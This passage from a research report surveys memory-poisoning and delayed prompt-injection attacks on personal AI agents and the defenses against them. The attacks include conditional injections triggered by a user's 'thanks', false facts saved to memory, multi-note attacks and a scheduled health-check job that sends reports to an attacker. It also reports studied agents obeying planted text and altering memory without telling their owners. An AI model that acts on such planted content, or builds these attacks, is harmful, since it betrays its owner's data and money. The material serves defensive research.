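| Useful findings from the whole session, in MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

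The study's best-known figures, 91 and 76 percent, are in the bottom row. They come from runs in which the agent was sent to read a single false post and its owner then gave the most explicit of the five orders. With a more natural request and a realistic amount of other reading, the false claim affected between 4 and 11 percent of later answers. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs in each row, from nine scenarios with five agents each. When the post was one of 20, the agents saved less in the fourth row than in the third, but a difference of two runs would account for that.

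The top row is a control: agents that had read the post but saved nothing were never misled in the new session, so memory very likely carried the false claim across. The result is less reassuring about safety, because OpenClaw, depending on its settings, can also save notes automatically before it compresses a long conversation. An owner who never asks for anything to be saved may still end up with the claim in memory.

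Web search helped more in the new session than in the old one. It cut the share of misled answers from 76 to 42 percent in the bottom row, and from 18 to 11 percent in the version with 20 posts. A claim recalled as a short note may be easier to doubt than one shown with approving comments, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

All the agents ran on one small model, which also judged whether their answers were misled. The researchers checked a sample by hand. The OpenClaw version dates from 24 January 2026. Three weeks later, somebody proposed a change that would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session's transcript. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leaves the main weakness in place, because the background reading and the owner's conversation still share a context.

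None of this is prompt injection, because the posts contained no instructions for the agent. An attacker who writes for the agent could presumably influence it more. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies outside content that makes personal agents change their memory without telling the owner, and presents MemGhost, a program that writes such content in a single attempt.

### What OpenClaw has changed since

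OpenClaw has changed since Rehberger and HiddenLayer attacked it by editing HEARTBEAT.md, the file that held its standing task list. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the list had moved into a database by October 2026, but the agent could still replace the whole list during a heartbeat. OpenClaw has since retired the separate heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the upgrade tool turns each existing heartbeat into an ordinary timed job.

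According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the right to create or change a timed job depends on whose message started the agent's turn. An owner or administrator can manage any job by asking the agent in a chat. Other people have narrower rights. For each administrative change, the software gives the agent a single-use permission that expires after 60 seconds.

These rules should stop a stranger who asks for a job directly. They help less when the stranger's text is in an email the owner has asked the agent to read, because the turn still belongs to the owner. The health check would also pass, because the owner does ask for it. Short-lived permissions prevent someone from reusing an old approval, but in both cases the approval is new.

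Each job can also keep notes for its next run. Only the owner, an operator or the job's own runs can write these notes, so other conversations can't change them. But a job that checks the mail every morning reads strangers' text during its own run. An injection in one morning's email could in principle add something to the notes the job reads the next day, which would recreate the old heartbeat attack inside a single job. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* now recommends using a separate agent with restricted rights to read Gmail. Following that advice would make both this attack and the email attack harder.

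A job also outlives the conversation that created it. When an owner deletes a chat with a linked job, OpenClaw warns that the job may keep running. An owner who deletes a suspicious conversation and ignores the warning removes the record of how the job was created but leaves the job in place.

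## Can a planted instruction be caught when it is read or stored?

A planted instruction can take effect only after the model reads it, and it can outlast the conversation only if the assistant saves it. A developer can put a check at both points. A scanner can examine incoming text before the model reads it, and a guard can examine each new note before the software stores it. Both have to recognise an attack that hasn't done any harm yet.

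### Scanning text before the model reads it

Most scanners give each text a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts. To compare scanners fairly, researchers set each one's threshold so that it flags the same small share of harmless texts, called the false-positive rate, and then count the attacks it catches.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three published scanners on injections that wait for a condition, such as the user saying "thanks". PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classify the text itself, while PIShield runs the text through a language model and classifies the model's internal activations. The test set had 1,870 documents with a conditional injection and 3,998 harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 did best at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, catching 52.7 percent of the injections, but at its default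 threshold it caught only 16.5 percent. To catch every injection, it would have had to flag 46 percent of the harmless documents, and the other two more than 90 percent.

The researchers also ran the scanners over the logs of a working agent built on Llama-3.3-70B. Without a defense, 34.3 percent of the planted instructions made the agent carry out the attacker's action. The researchers then retrained the scanners on conditional injections and repeated both tests. The table includes DeFuse, a scanner they built. They set every threshold in the table to target a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

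| Scanner | Caught in documents, as released | Attacks still succeeding, as released | Caught in documents, retrained | Attacks still succeeding, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 87.8% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 89.5% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | – | 99.6% | 25.8% |

PIShield, as released, did worst on documents and best on the agent's logs, probably because of what each contained. Some of the test documents came from collections of chatbot requests, which are full of ordinary instructions. At its default threshold, PIShield flagged 98 percent of the harmless texts from one such collection but none from Wikipedia. The agent's logs were mostly structured data returned by tools, where an instruction stands out more. A scanner's score on documents is therefore a poor guide to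 how it will perform inside a product.

Retraining helped Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard a great deal without any change to their design, because they had lacked examples. But after retraining, both also flagged 39 to 47 percent of harmless Wikipedia text at the default threshold. Prompt Guard 2 did not have this problem after its first pass through the training data. Its overall score kept improving as the problem grew, so a developer who picked the version with the best overall score would have picked one that flagged more harmless text. PIShield did poorly after retraining because the researchers retrained it on short extracts and then applied it to much longer texts.

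These success rates make the scanners look slightly better than they are. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the scanner flagged anything the agent had read in that run, even if it was not the planted text. They also didn't measure how well the agent would have done its job with the flagged text removed.

Developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore instructions in tool results. A model trained this way, SecAlign, resisted every immediate injection in the same test environment but still carried out 11.8 percent of the conditional ones, compared with 27.5 percent for the untrained model. All of these failures happened on the later turn, after the user sent a new message. Further training on such cases lowered the figure to 9.6 percent. The retrained scanners did slightly better on conditional injections but let 8 to 13 percent of immediate ones succeed. Szczepaniak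 and colleagues therefore recommend using both model training and a scanner. They argue that phrasing a command as a future condition makes the model's training less effective against it, but also makes the sentence longer and more distinctive, and so easier for a scanner to find.

### How DeFuse works, and where it fails

Szczepaniak and colleagues trained DeFuse on 7,844 samples. Half were ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. A program generated the other half by combining sentence templates, condition words, triggers and malicious requests. It can produce about 800,000 different conditional injections this way.

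DeFuse examines a document in three steps.

1. It cuts the text into overlapping windows of 15 words, starting a new window every five words.
2. It converts each window into a list of 384 numbers that represent its words, and a simple classifier scores the list.
3. It gives the document the score of its highest-scoring window.

The windows are short because a single planted sentence in a long email would barely change a score for the whole text. DeFuse doesn't run a large model, so it takes about a millisecond per document on a laptop, while the other three take between 31 and 139 milliseconds.

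At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, DeFuse cut attack success from 34.3 to 3.0 percent. The retrained older scanners cut it to 7.5 and 8.1 percent at a false-positive rate of only 1 percent. When the researchers aimed for 1 percent with DeFuse too, 25.8 percent of attacks succeeded. DeFuse had given 4.5 percent of the harmless tool results a score of almost exactly 1, the maximum, so no threshold could flag only the top 1 percent. The nearest threshold flagged just 0.1 percent of harmless texts and missed most of the attacks. A developer who wants few false alarms would do better with one of the retrained older scanners.

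Long documents cause a different problem. One high-scoring window is enough to flag a document, so every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window has a probability *p* of being flagged, a harmless document with *n* windows has a probability of about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 2,000-word document with a planted sentence has 402 windows. If DeFuse flagged 1 percent of harmless windows (*p* = 0.01), a harmless document of that size would have a 98 percent chance of a false alarm. The formula treats windows as independent, which is only roughly true because they overlap. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, DeFuse could flag no more than about one harmless window in 7,800.

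Document length has a large effect in practice. With a threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless Enron emails, DeFuse flagged 46 percent of Wikipedia articles and 84 percent of a set of long government reports. When the researchers cut the same kinds of text to 100 words and set the threshold on emails of that length, DeFuse flagged 8.5 and 5.5 percent, so the higher rates were mostly due to length rather than subject matter. The researchers recommend adjusting the threshold to the length of the document.

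DeFuse handled new wording fairly well. On test injections built from templates, triggers and requests held out of training, it caught 88 percent, with a false-positive rate of 4.7 percent. But its detection depends on how a condition is phrased, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid detection. An attacker with a copy of DeFuse could try different wordings until one got through, much as Zang and colleagues tuned their memory attack on copies of the victim's system.

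### One planted document in 10,000

A scanner with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would raise mostly false alarms, because nearly everything an assistant reads is harmless. If one document in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, the scanner will flag about 500 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Even if it also catches the planted one, only one alarm in 501 is real. Someone whose assistant reads 100 documents a day would get five false alarms a day and a real one about every three months.

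Reducing the rate to 1 percent still leaves about 100 false alarms for each real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. A test with 3,998 harmless documents is too small to measure a rate that low. The limited evidence suggests that a scanner this strict would miss many injections. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set DeFuse's threshold so that it flagged no harmless documents in the test with unfamiliar wording, it caught only 35 percent of the injections on average, and the figure varied widely between runs.

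The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and an assistant that reads mail for a company's finance director may face a higher one. The harm from false alarms also depends on what the software does with a flagged document. Hiding 500 harmless emails from the assistant would make it much less useful. Letting it read them but save nothing from them would inconvenience the owner far less.

### Checking a note before the agent saves it

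A scanner on incoming text can catch a planted instruction only when the text arrives. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that filtering the current prompt cannot undo an earlier write to memory. A guard on the memory store provides a second chance to catch the instruction. It has less text to check, because an agent that is selective about what it remembers writes much less than it reads. It also checks the note in the wording that will later return to the model's context.

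Li and colleagues tested three defenses on four models, with 450 cases per model. The attacker's text was in the conversation, in long-term memory or in a saved skill. Without a defense, 31.8 percent of the attacks succeeded.

- Instructions about reliability, added to the agent's prompt, reduced this to 21.4 percent.
- A guard model that scanned tool results and marked unsafe ones as untrusted reduced it to 19.8 percent.
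- A different guard model that scanned tool results, and also checked each change to memory or skills before the agent saved it, reduced it to 16.4 percent.

The last of these did best overall, but it combined the extra check with a new guard model, so the check may have contributed nothing to the 3.4-point improvement. In a third of the cases, the text stayed in the conversation, where a guard on the memory store cannot check it. With one of the four models, Qwen3.5-Flash, scanning tool results alone worked slightly better. The comparison measures only attack success, not how many legitimate notes the guard blocked.

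Torres and colleagues tested a guard, AM-Sentry, that examines every candidate memory before it enters the store, under one of three policies. Under the loosest, a language model judges whether the memory is likely to be useful. The middle policy applies a formula to the model's scores for the memory's source, reliability, type and usefulness. The strictest uses seven scores.

1. A language model scores the note on whether it could change the agent's behavior, whether it affects sensitive data, and how far to trust its source. It also scores whether the note contradicts other memories, gives orders, can be verified and has a clear use.
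2. If the note could do harm by changing the agent's behavior, the software rejects it, whatever the other scores.
3. Otherwise, the software combines the other six scores, giving the most weight to sensitive data and source, and rejects notes with a low total.
4. A second model looks at the scores and at where the note came from, in case an injection in the note has fooled the first model.

Under the strictest policy, agents using three of the four models stored 15 percent of the attacks on average, down from about 98 percent without a guard. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model that struggled with the long checklist and let in 77 percent. A guard that relies on a language model's judgement is limited by that model's ability, which is a reason not to use a cheap one to save money.

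AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, dropping any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain orders or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen and the strictest policy, fewer than 12 percent of attacks succeeded on average with the three stronger models, and 20 percent with Llama. The screen may have added little for the stronger models, because undefended agents acted on only about 60 percent of the planted memories they retrieved. At that rate, if 15 percent of planted memories were stored, about 9 percent of attacks would succeed even without the screen.

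The guard only slightly reduced the accuracy of the agents' answers. Torres and colleagues tested the agents on facts and tasks from a simulated working week, including changes such as extended deadlines. They scored how closely answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In the memory design they report most fully, the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. It fell more with Llama, because Llama also rejected legitimate notes. The researchers wrote the working week themselves and chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and their attacker did not know about the guard.

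*MemoryDojo* leaves testing defenses to later work, but one of the memory systems it studies filters text as a side effect. Mem0, which keeps only the facts it extracts, stored an untuned attack 61 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for the other four systems. Tuning the attack for Mem0 raised this to 77 percent. Mem0 also seems to have lost useful material. In runs that began with a long history of ordinary conversations, it answered questions about that history least accurately, at 64 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best system. The systems differ in many other ways, so the extraction may not be the whole reason.

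### A false fact contains no instruction to find

In Nadia's case, the planted note could falsely state that she serves rhubarb to guests. The note would contain no condition, command or mention of memory. DeFuse looks for the wording of a condition, so it would find nothing to detect. In the tests by Li and colleagues, corrupted information achieved the attacker's goal more often than planted instructions did.

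Dash and colleagues used MPBench to test how well four defenses against ordinary prompt injection recognise attacks on memory. They separated attacks with a visible cue (heavy repetition, a condition or a command to remember something) from attacks that look like normal content, such as a false statement of company policy or an invented record of a past task.

| Defense | Caught, with a visible cue | Caught, looks like normal content | Harmless texts flagged |
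|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections, performed best of the four. It caught 67.7 percent of all attacks but missed more than half of those without a visible cue. Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap when they used PromptArmor with a GPT model. It caught 85 percent of their attacks when the text gave orders, but only 6 percent when the text stated false facts or made polite requests.

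Defenses against prompt injection work poorly against false facts planted in memory, because these defenses look for text that tries to control the model. An agent saves a false fact because the fact looks worth remembering. One MPBench document describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure for staying connected to the office network. The agent saves this as network policy, just as it would save a true statement about the printers.

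Both studies retrained PIGuard. In one, retraining raised its detection of conditional injections from 40.5 to 89.5 percent at the same false-positive rate. In the other, which used MPBench, retraining raised detection only from 38 to 48 percent, and PIGuard flagged far more harmless texts. A scanner can learn to recognize the form of a conditional injection, but it can't use form to tell a well-written false fact from a true one.

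Dash and colleagues conclude that the check for planted instructions belongs at the point where the agent writes to memory, and that developers should first narrow the rules on what the agent may save. OpenClaw, which has stricter rules than Hermes, stored 34 percent of the attacks on average, compared with 67 percent for Hermes.

Moving the check does not solve the problem by itself, as AM-Sentry's middle policy shows. It accepts a note if

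0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability > 0.4

and

type × (1 − source) < 0.6.

The second test multiplies a note's type score by 1 minus its source score. An order counts as 1 for type, a preference as 0.5, contact details as 0.1 and a fact as 0. The source score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. An order from a stranger therefore scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the policy rejects it. But a stranger's email with a colleague's supposed new address scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and a plain fact scores 0 no matter who sent it. If the model judges such a note essential, the note also passes the first test, even with a reliability of zero, because 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4. This helps explain why the policy still let in 70 percent or more of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy works better because it is also based on what a note could make the agent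 do, such as redirect someone's mail to a new address, whether or not the note is phrased as an order.

Guards that look for notes unlike the rest of the store, and guards that attach a cryptographic signature to each note, also have trouble with false facts. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) objects that an attacker can make a false note look ordinary, and that a signature proves which component wrote a note but not that the note is true. The second objection applies to the attacks in this report because the victim's own assistant writes the note and would sign the attacker's claim as its own.

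### Harm that no single note contains

A guard that examines one note at a time can also miss an attack spread over several. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,227 cases in a test suite called *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. In one example, the agent learns in turn, on three separate occasions, that the company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Each note is plausible by itself, but an agent that combines them sends the company's software to the attacker.

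To confirm that the notes work together, the researchers remove them from the agent's context and measure how much its answer changes. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the changes from removing each of two notes alone, and *d*₁₂ the change from removing both. They calculate

*d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁₂.

If the attack needs both notes, removing either one or both restores the correct answer. If a restored answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one note causes all the harm, removing the other has no effect, so the result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

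Checking notes for consistency before saving them stopped many attacks that used a single harmful note. It was much less reliable against attacks in several parts, and against notes that matter only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares the monthly accounts. Gao and colleagues see a dilemma, because a guard lets the attack in if it accepts every plausible note but makes the memory useless if it rejects such notes.

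### What the checks cost when nobody attacks

Attacks are rare, so almost all the text a defense checks is harmless. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured four defenses on ordinary conversations without attacks, using 750 turns and 255 questions in each of three runs. All runs used the same agent, memory software and model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

Two of the defenses never blocked anything. One searched for typical injection phrases, and the other rejected text that did not come from the user, but the test conversations contained no such text. A third asked the model whether each turn looked suspicious before the agent could save anything from it, and blocked 0.4 percent of turns. The fourth asked the model whether to trust each memory when the agent retrieved it. It rejected only 2.2 percent of the memories it judged, but 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one memory.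 An auditor examined 50 of those rejections and found any justification in the content for only two.

None of the four defenses measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. For the filter on retrieved memories, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. All four together used 4.5 percent more tokens. These effects are small, but an inbox full of invoices and delivery notices would probably set off more false alarms than a friendly conversation does. The study also did not measure protection, and the two defenses with no measured drawbacks may do little against a false fact or an email that the user has pasted in.

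The filter on retrieved memories may have done badly because it received only one short extracted sentence, while the check before saving received the whole turn and who had said it. Bhowmik cautions that the two also used different prompts. The same lack of information makes Nadia's note hard to judge. "The user serves rhubarb to guests" is a good memory if Nadia said it but a suspicious one if it came from a newsletter, and the sentence doesn't show which. If the model dropped the source when it wrote the note, as Zhan and colleagues found models often do, a guard that receives only the finished note cannot recover it. The software therefore has to record the source before the model writes the note, and keep the two together.

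## Can a deferred action be stopped at the moment it runs?

A record of where a note came from can stop a deferred action only if the software checks it before the agent places an order, sends a message or creates a job. The check only has to establish whether a stranger's text contributed to the action, which doesn't require recognising an attack. In 2,520 attack runs, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found that no tested defense kept the attacker's rule out of memory. Wherever the agent could still use its recall tool, it retrieved the rule every time, so those defenses differed only in how often the agent then obeyed it. The failure to keep the rule out of memory is less surprising given that none of the tested defenses intercepted the write, but the results show how much can depend on the final step, when the agent acts on what it has retrieved.

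### One rule at three scopes

An agent should not take a sensitive action because of text from someone its owner doesn't trust. Developers can approximate this basic rule by blocking sensitive tools after the agent reads such text, and the main choice is how long the block lasts.

Google's block on Gemini lasted only one turn, so an action that waited for a "thanks" could run after the block had ended. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a block that can last for the rest of the session. Once the model has read outside text, software outside the model treats the model's whole state as contaminated and withdraws high-risk capabilities. They return only after a context reset or clearance from outside the model, such as a check by fixed rules or the owner's explicit approval.

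The session block would stop attacks that wait for the user's next message, but it ends when the context is reset, and a planted memory survives the reset. When Nadia closes her session on 2 March, for example, the note about rhubarb stays. The design therefore has a separate layer for files that return to the context after someone has written to them.

The third option is to attach the restriction to the text and everything derived from it. A summary of the newsletter then carries the newsletter's label, and so do a memory note made from the summary and a job made from the note.

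| What the block covers | When it ends | Instruction that waits for "thanks" | Memory note recalled next month | Job created from that note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn that read the text | At the user's next message | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| The rest of the session | At a context reset or clearance | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Anything derived from the text | When no untrusted text contributed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

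The first two blocks can prevent the note from being saved if they withhold the memory tool. Withholding the tool doesn't help when the software writes memories by itself after the session, as Amazon Bedrock did. Only the third block covers memory and schedules, and it works only if the label survives every rewrite and every period in storage.

### Keeping the label through a summary

Labels can disappear even within one conversation. When a long conversation nears the model's limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the summary went back into the conversation as a message from the user.

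Some defenses infer an agent's permissions from the user's request. One of them, Progent, turns the request into a list of permitted tool calls. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request, because the agent finished only 12 percent of later tasks when the list was fixed at the start, compared with 68 percent when it was rewritten. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment. After compaction, the summary lists the payment as unfinished work, and Progent permits it because it treats the summary as the user's request.

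The attacker doesn't need to give the agent an instruction. In another test, the user had said which account to pay, and a notice from the attacker listed a different account without telling the agent to use it. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59 percent when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to that account.

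Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a forger is good enough that *D* = 0.1. A system that accepts 95 percent of genuine invoices must then accept at least 85 percent of the forged ones. A better model or a better prompt can't get below that, because the missing information is who wrote the text.

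One proposed remedy is to give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The software authenticates each user message with a cryptographic code when it arrives and keeps it word for word when the conversation is compacted into a summary. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system reads only the authenticated messages. If a message is missing or out of order, the system permits no actions. In 40 test runs under attack, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. The remedy protects details that the user stated, such as the account for the rent, but if the user left a detail to a document, the software has to know where the document came from.

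Storing labels until the action runs is the easier half of the problem. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps labels in the file system's record of each file, so they last between sessions and apply under every name the file has. A label on a line in a task file could therefore still exist at the next heartbeat. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) saves its labels with the agent's memory and reloads them later. In its example, the agent stores a confidential forecast on the first day and uses it in a report on the fourth.

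Paraphrased text is harder to handle. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels get lost when models combine and rewrite their inputs, while distrusting everything derived from outside text could prevent much useful work. Maloyan and Namiot designed their gate to avoid losing labels, at the risk of blocking useful work.

### Maloyan and Namiot's gate

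Each piece of text that enters the agent is labeled with the channel it came through, the person who sent it and the device they used. The owner decides which people and devices to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too crude, because the owner's mother and a fraudster can both send email.

Write *S*(*x*) for the set of labels on a text *x*. If the agent produces a new text from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

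*S*(new) = *S*(*x*₁) ∪ *S*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*x*ₙ).

The new text inherits every label from its sources, and no later step removes them. Dorothy Denning published the general form of this rule in 1976, for ordinary computer programs. Maloyan and Namiot also apply it to the tool call. The model writes the call after reading everything in its context, so the call inherits all the labels there. If an attacker gets the model to reword a planted note, the call still inherits the note's labels, because the model has read the note.

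The gate checks actions whose effects leave the agent's own process, outlast the session or change something that another person or program will read. The list includes:

- sending messages and any other network traffic
- writing files outside a scratch area, and running all but a few listed commands on the computer
- creating, changing, installing or running skills and other add-ons
- creating, changing or removing scheduled jobs
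- changing the system prompt, the start-up files or the settings that choose a model
- reading the contact list, with a default limit of ten times in 24 hours
- issuing an approval.

The gate refuses any other change that is not on the list, except saving a memory. A note outlasts the session, but the design labels it and lets the agent save it, leaving the decision until the agent tries to act on the note.

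If *T* is the set of trusted labels, the gate allows an action *a* when

*S*(*a*) ⊆ *T*, or the owner has approved exactly *a*.

It also refuses if the software can't list everything that contributed, or if any contributor has no label.

Each approval covers one exact action. The software puts the action into a standard form, then computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the kind of action, the texts that contributed, the arguments, the target and the owner's device. Changing one character of a web address changes the fingerprint. The owner's approval contains that fingerprint, an expiry time and a number that works only once. It arrives from a separate device over a channel the model can't write to, and the software marks the number as used before the action runs. An attacker can't reuse the approval for a different action or a second copy of the same one.

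### The health check, label by label

In the health-check attack, a stranger's email recommends a daily report and supplies the attacker's address for it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the report. The table shows the labels at each stage of the attack. It omits the agent's standing instructions, which carry the owner's label throughout.

| What happens | Text or action | Labels |
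|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The email | Stranger |
| The agent summarises it into memory | The note, with the address | Stranger |
| The owner asks for the health check | The request | Owner |
| The agent retrieves the note | Everything now in the context | Owner, stranger |
| The model writes the tool call | The call, with the address | Owner, stranger |
| The software is about to create the job | The job | Owner, stranger: refused without approval |

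OpenClaw's existing check considered only who made the request, which was the owner. The gate also detects the stranger's influence, because the owner's request adds a label without removing the label already on the note. This still works after several days, even if the owner has deleted the email.

The gate doesn't check whether the address is legitimate. If the owner approves the job without looking at where the reports will go, the attack succeeds with a valid approval.

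### What the theorem assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate lets through either had only trusted contributors or had a fresh approval, from a trusted owner, for that exact action. The proof needs seven assumptions:

1. Every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints in the software.
2. The software sets each label from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit it.
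3. The software can list everything the model has read, and refuses the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only over the protected channel.
5. Nobody can forge the owner's signature on an approval.
6. The record of spent approvals is permanent, and no two approvals share a number.
7. Two different actions never have the same fingerprint in practice.

The last four are familiar engineering, though most owners of a home-made assistant don't have a hardware-protected approval device. The first is the most demanding. An add-on that calls the operating system directly would bypass the checkpoints, so the researchers require a sandbox around the whole agent. The theorem concerns where text came from, so it doesn't protect against a trusted source that is wrong. If the owner pasted the stranger's email into the chat, the text would presumably carry the owner's label.

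The researchers built five of the gate's ten checkpoints, enough to cover the route from an email through memory to the scheduler, and ran them against stand-ins for two OpenClaw functions. The gate refused the health-check job and accepted one that involved only the owner. They have not built the checkpoints for shell commands, file writes, outgoing traffic, skill creation and skill loading. Of the 42 tests that come with the code, 13 only confirm that the OpenClaw source lines the paper relies on are at the locations it gives.

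The paper contains no measured success rates for the gate. The researchers preregistered a test plan with at least 200 runs per condition, a delay of 50 harmless turns before the trigger, and 50 ordinary tasks to measure any loss of usefulness. Other researchers have measured gates built on similar principles, and their results are described below.

### Why approving a tool by name is not enough

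OpenClaw already has an approval system for shell commands, but it doesn't cover the scheduler. Approval is based on the tool and the command the owner can see, not on where the data in the command came from.

Requiring the owner's approval for the scheduler too would not help much. Suppose the owner approves the scheduling tool on Monday, for a reminder to water the plants, and the software remembers the choice. On Thursday, the software lets the health check through without asking. If the software asks every time, the owner is asked to approve a scheduled job just after requesting one, and says yes.

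Maloyan and Namiot's gate would let the reminder run without approval, because only the owner contributed to it. It would require the owner's approval for the health check, and could show that a stranger's email was involved. The gate therefore requires approval less often than a system that goes by tool names when a session has no outside text, but may require it far more often when there is a lot.

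### CaMeL, FIDES and the session boundary

Two systems from 2025 brought this kind of tracking, known as information-flow control, to language-model agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues) introduced CaMeL, which has a model turn the user's request into a small program before any untrusted text arrives, then tracks the origin of each value as the program runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues) introduced FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is and checks those labels before the agent calls a tool.

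CaMeL and FIDES were each built to protect a single task or session. Ouyang and Hou (2026) report in *MemLineage* that FIDES does not keep its labels when the agent writes derived text to memory. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, puts both systems in the same class and tests a stand-in for that class. The stand-in treats everything in memory as clean. When the text kept its original form, attacks through memory succeeded 84 percent of the time, the same rate as with no defense. A system designed to trust memory could hardly have done better, and Louck did not test CaMeL or FIDES directly. Still, the result shows how little protection remains when labels do not carry over between sessions.

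MemLineage, a defense from 2026, carries untrusted labels from source texts into memory. Every memory has a cryptographic signature and a list of the texts it came from. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1, and a memory inherits the untrusted label through any link stronger than a set threshold. Ouyang and Hou tested this by having an agent summarise an outside document in one session and recall only the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The trial was small, and most of their other results come from scripted attacks with no live model.

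The strengths are a weak point. Suppose a model scores the first link at 0.9 and each further rewrite reduces the score by 30 percent. The fifth link then has a strength of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite, and the memory counts as trusted. Giving every source full strength prevents this and has the same effect as Maloyan and Namiot's union rule. MemLineage also treats a memory with no recorded source as trusted, unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. That setting blocks sensitive actions based on such memories, including some that the user dictated.

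Louck fixes the label when text arrives and never lets a model's judgement weaken it. Neither text from an untrusted source nor anything derived from it can justify a payment, a purchase, a changed setting or an outgoing message. The restriction lifts only if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm the value in question, or if the user gives a single-use approval tied to the exact action.

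Across eight models, this defense stopped all 192 attacks of each of four types. In three of the types, the attacker tries to disguise where the text came from by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it or planting several copies that seem to agree. Without a defense, those three types succeeded 68 percent of the time on average. Every legitimate action with proper confirmation still went ahead. The result also held in Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the labels were in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Attacks still never succeeded when eight sessions, rather than none, came between planting and trigger.

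Louck wrote most of the scenarios, but the system also blocked all 1,152 runs of four attacks published by other researchers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, which matters less than usual because the block depends on data being labeled correctly when it arrives, not on the model. The system doesn't prevent false answers, because giving an answer is not one of the restricted actions. A planted memory could still lead an assistant to tell an administrator that a software flaw is harmless.

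### Testing what caused the action

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's last step without the suspicious text, rather than keeping labels, and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. It applies this test each time a tool or memory search returns a result.

1. The software saves the state of the agent and notes the action it proposes next.
2. It asks the model whether the returned text is trying to direct the agent, and if so, which passages.
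3. It removes those passages and runs the step again with the user's request unchanged. Nothing in these reruns takes effect.
4. If the proposed action disappears, the software treats the passages as its cause. The agent then continues from the cleaned text.

This test raises an alarm only if a second comparison, with the user's request masked, supports the same conclusion. In one case, a user asked the agent to add a lunch to the calendar, and the description of another event contained an instruction to forward the user's email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the lunch event. It still made both proposals when the planted text was removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent's third proposal, reading the unread email, disappeared when the text was removed, and AgentSentry stopped it. The lunch was still added to the calendar.

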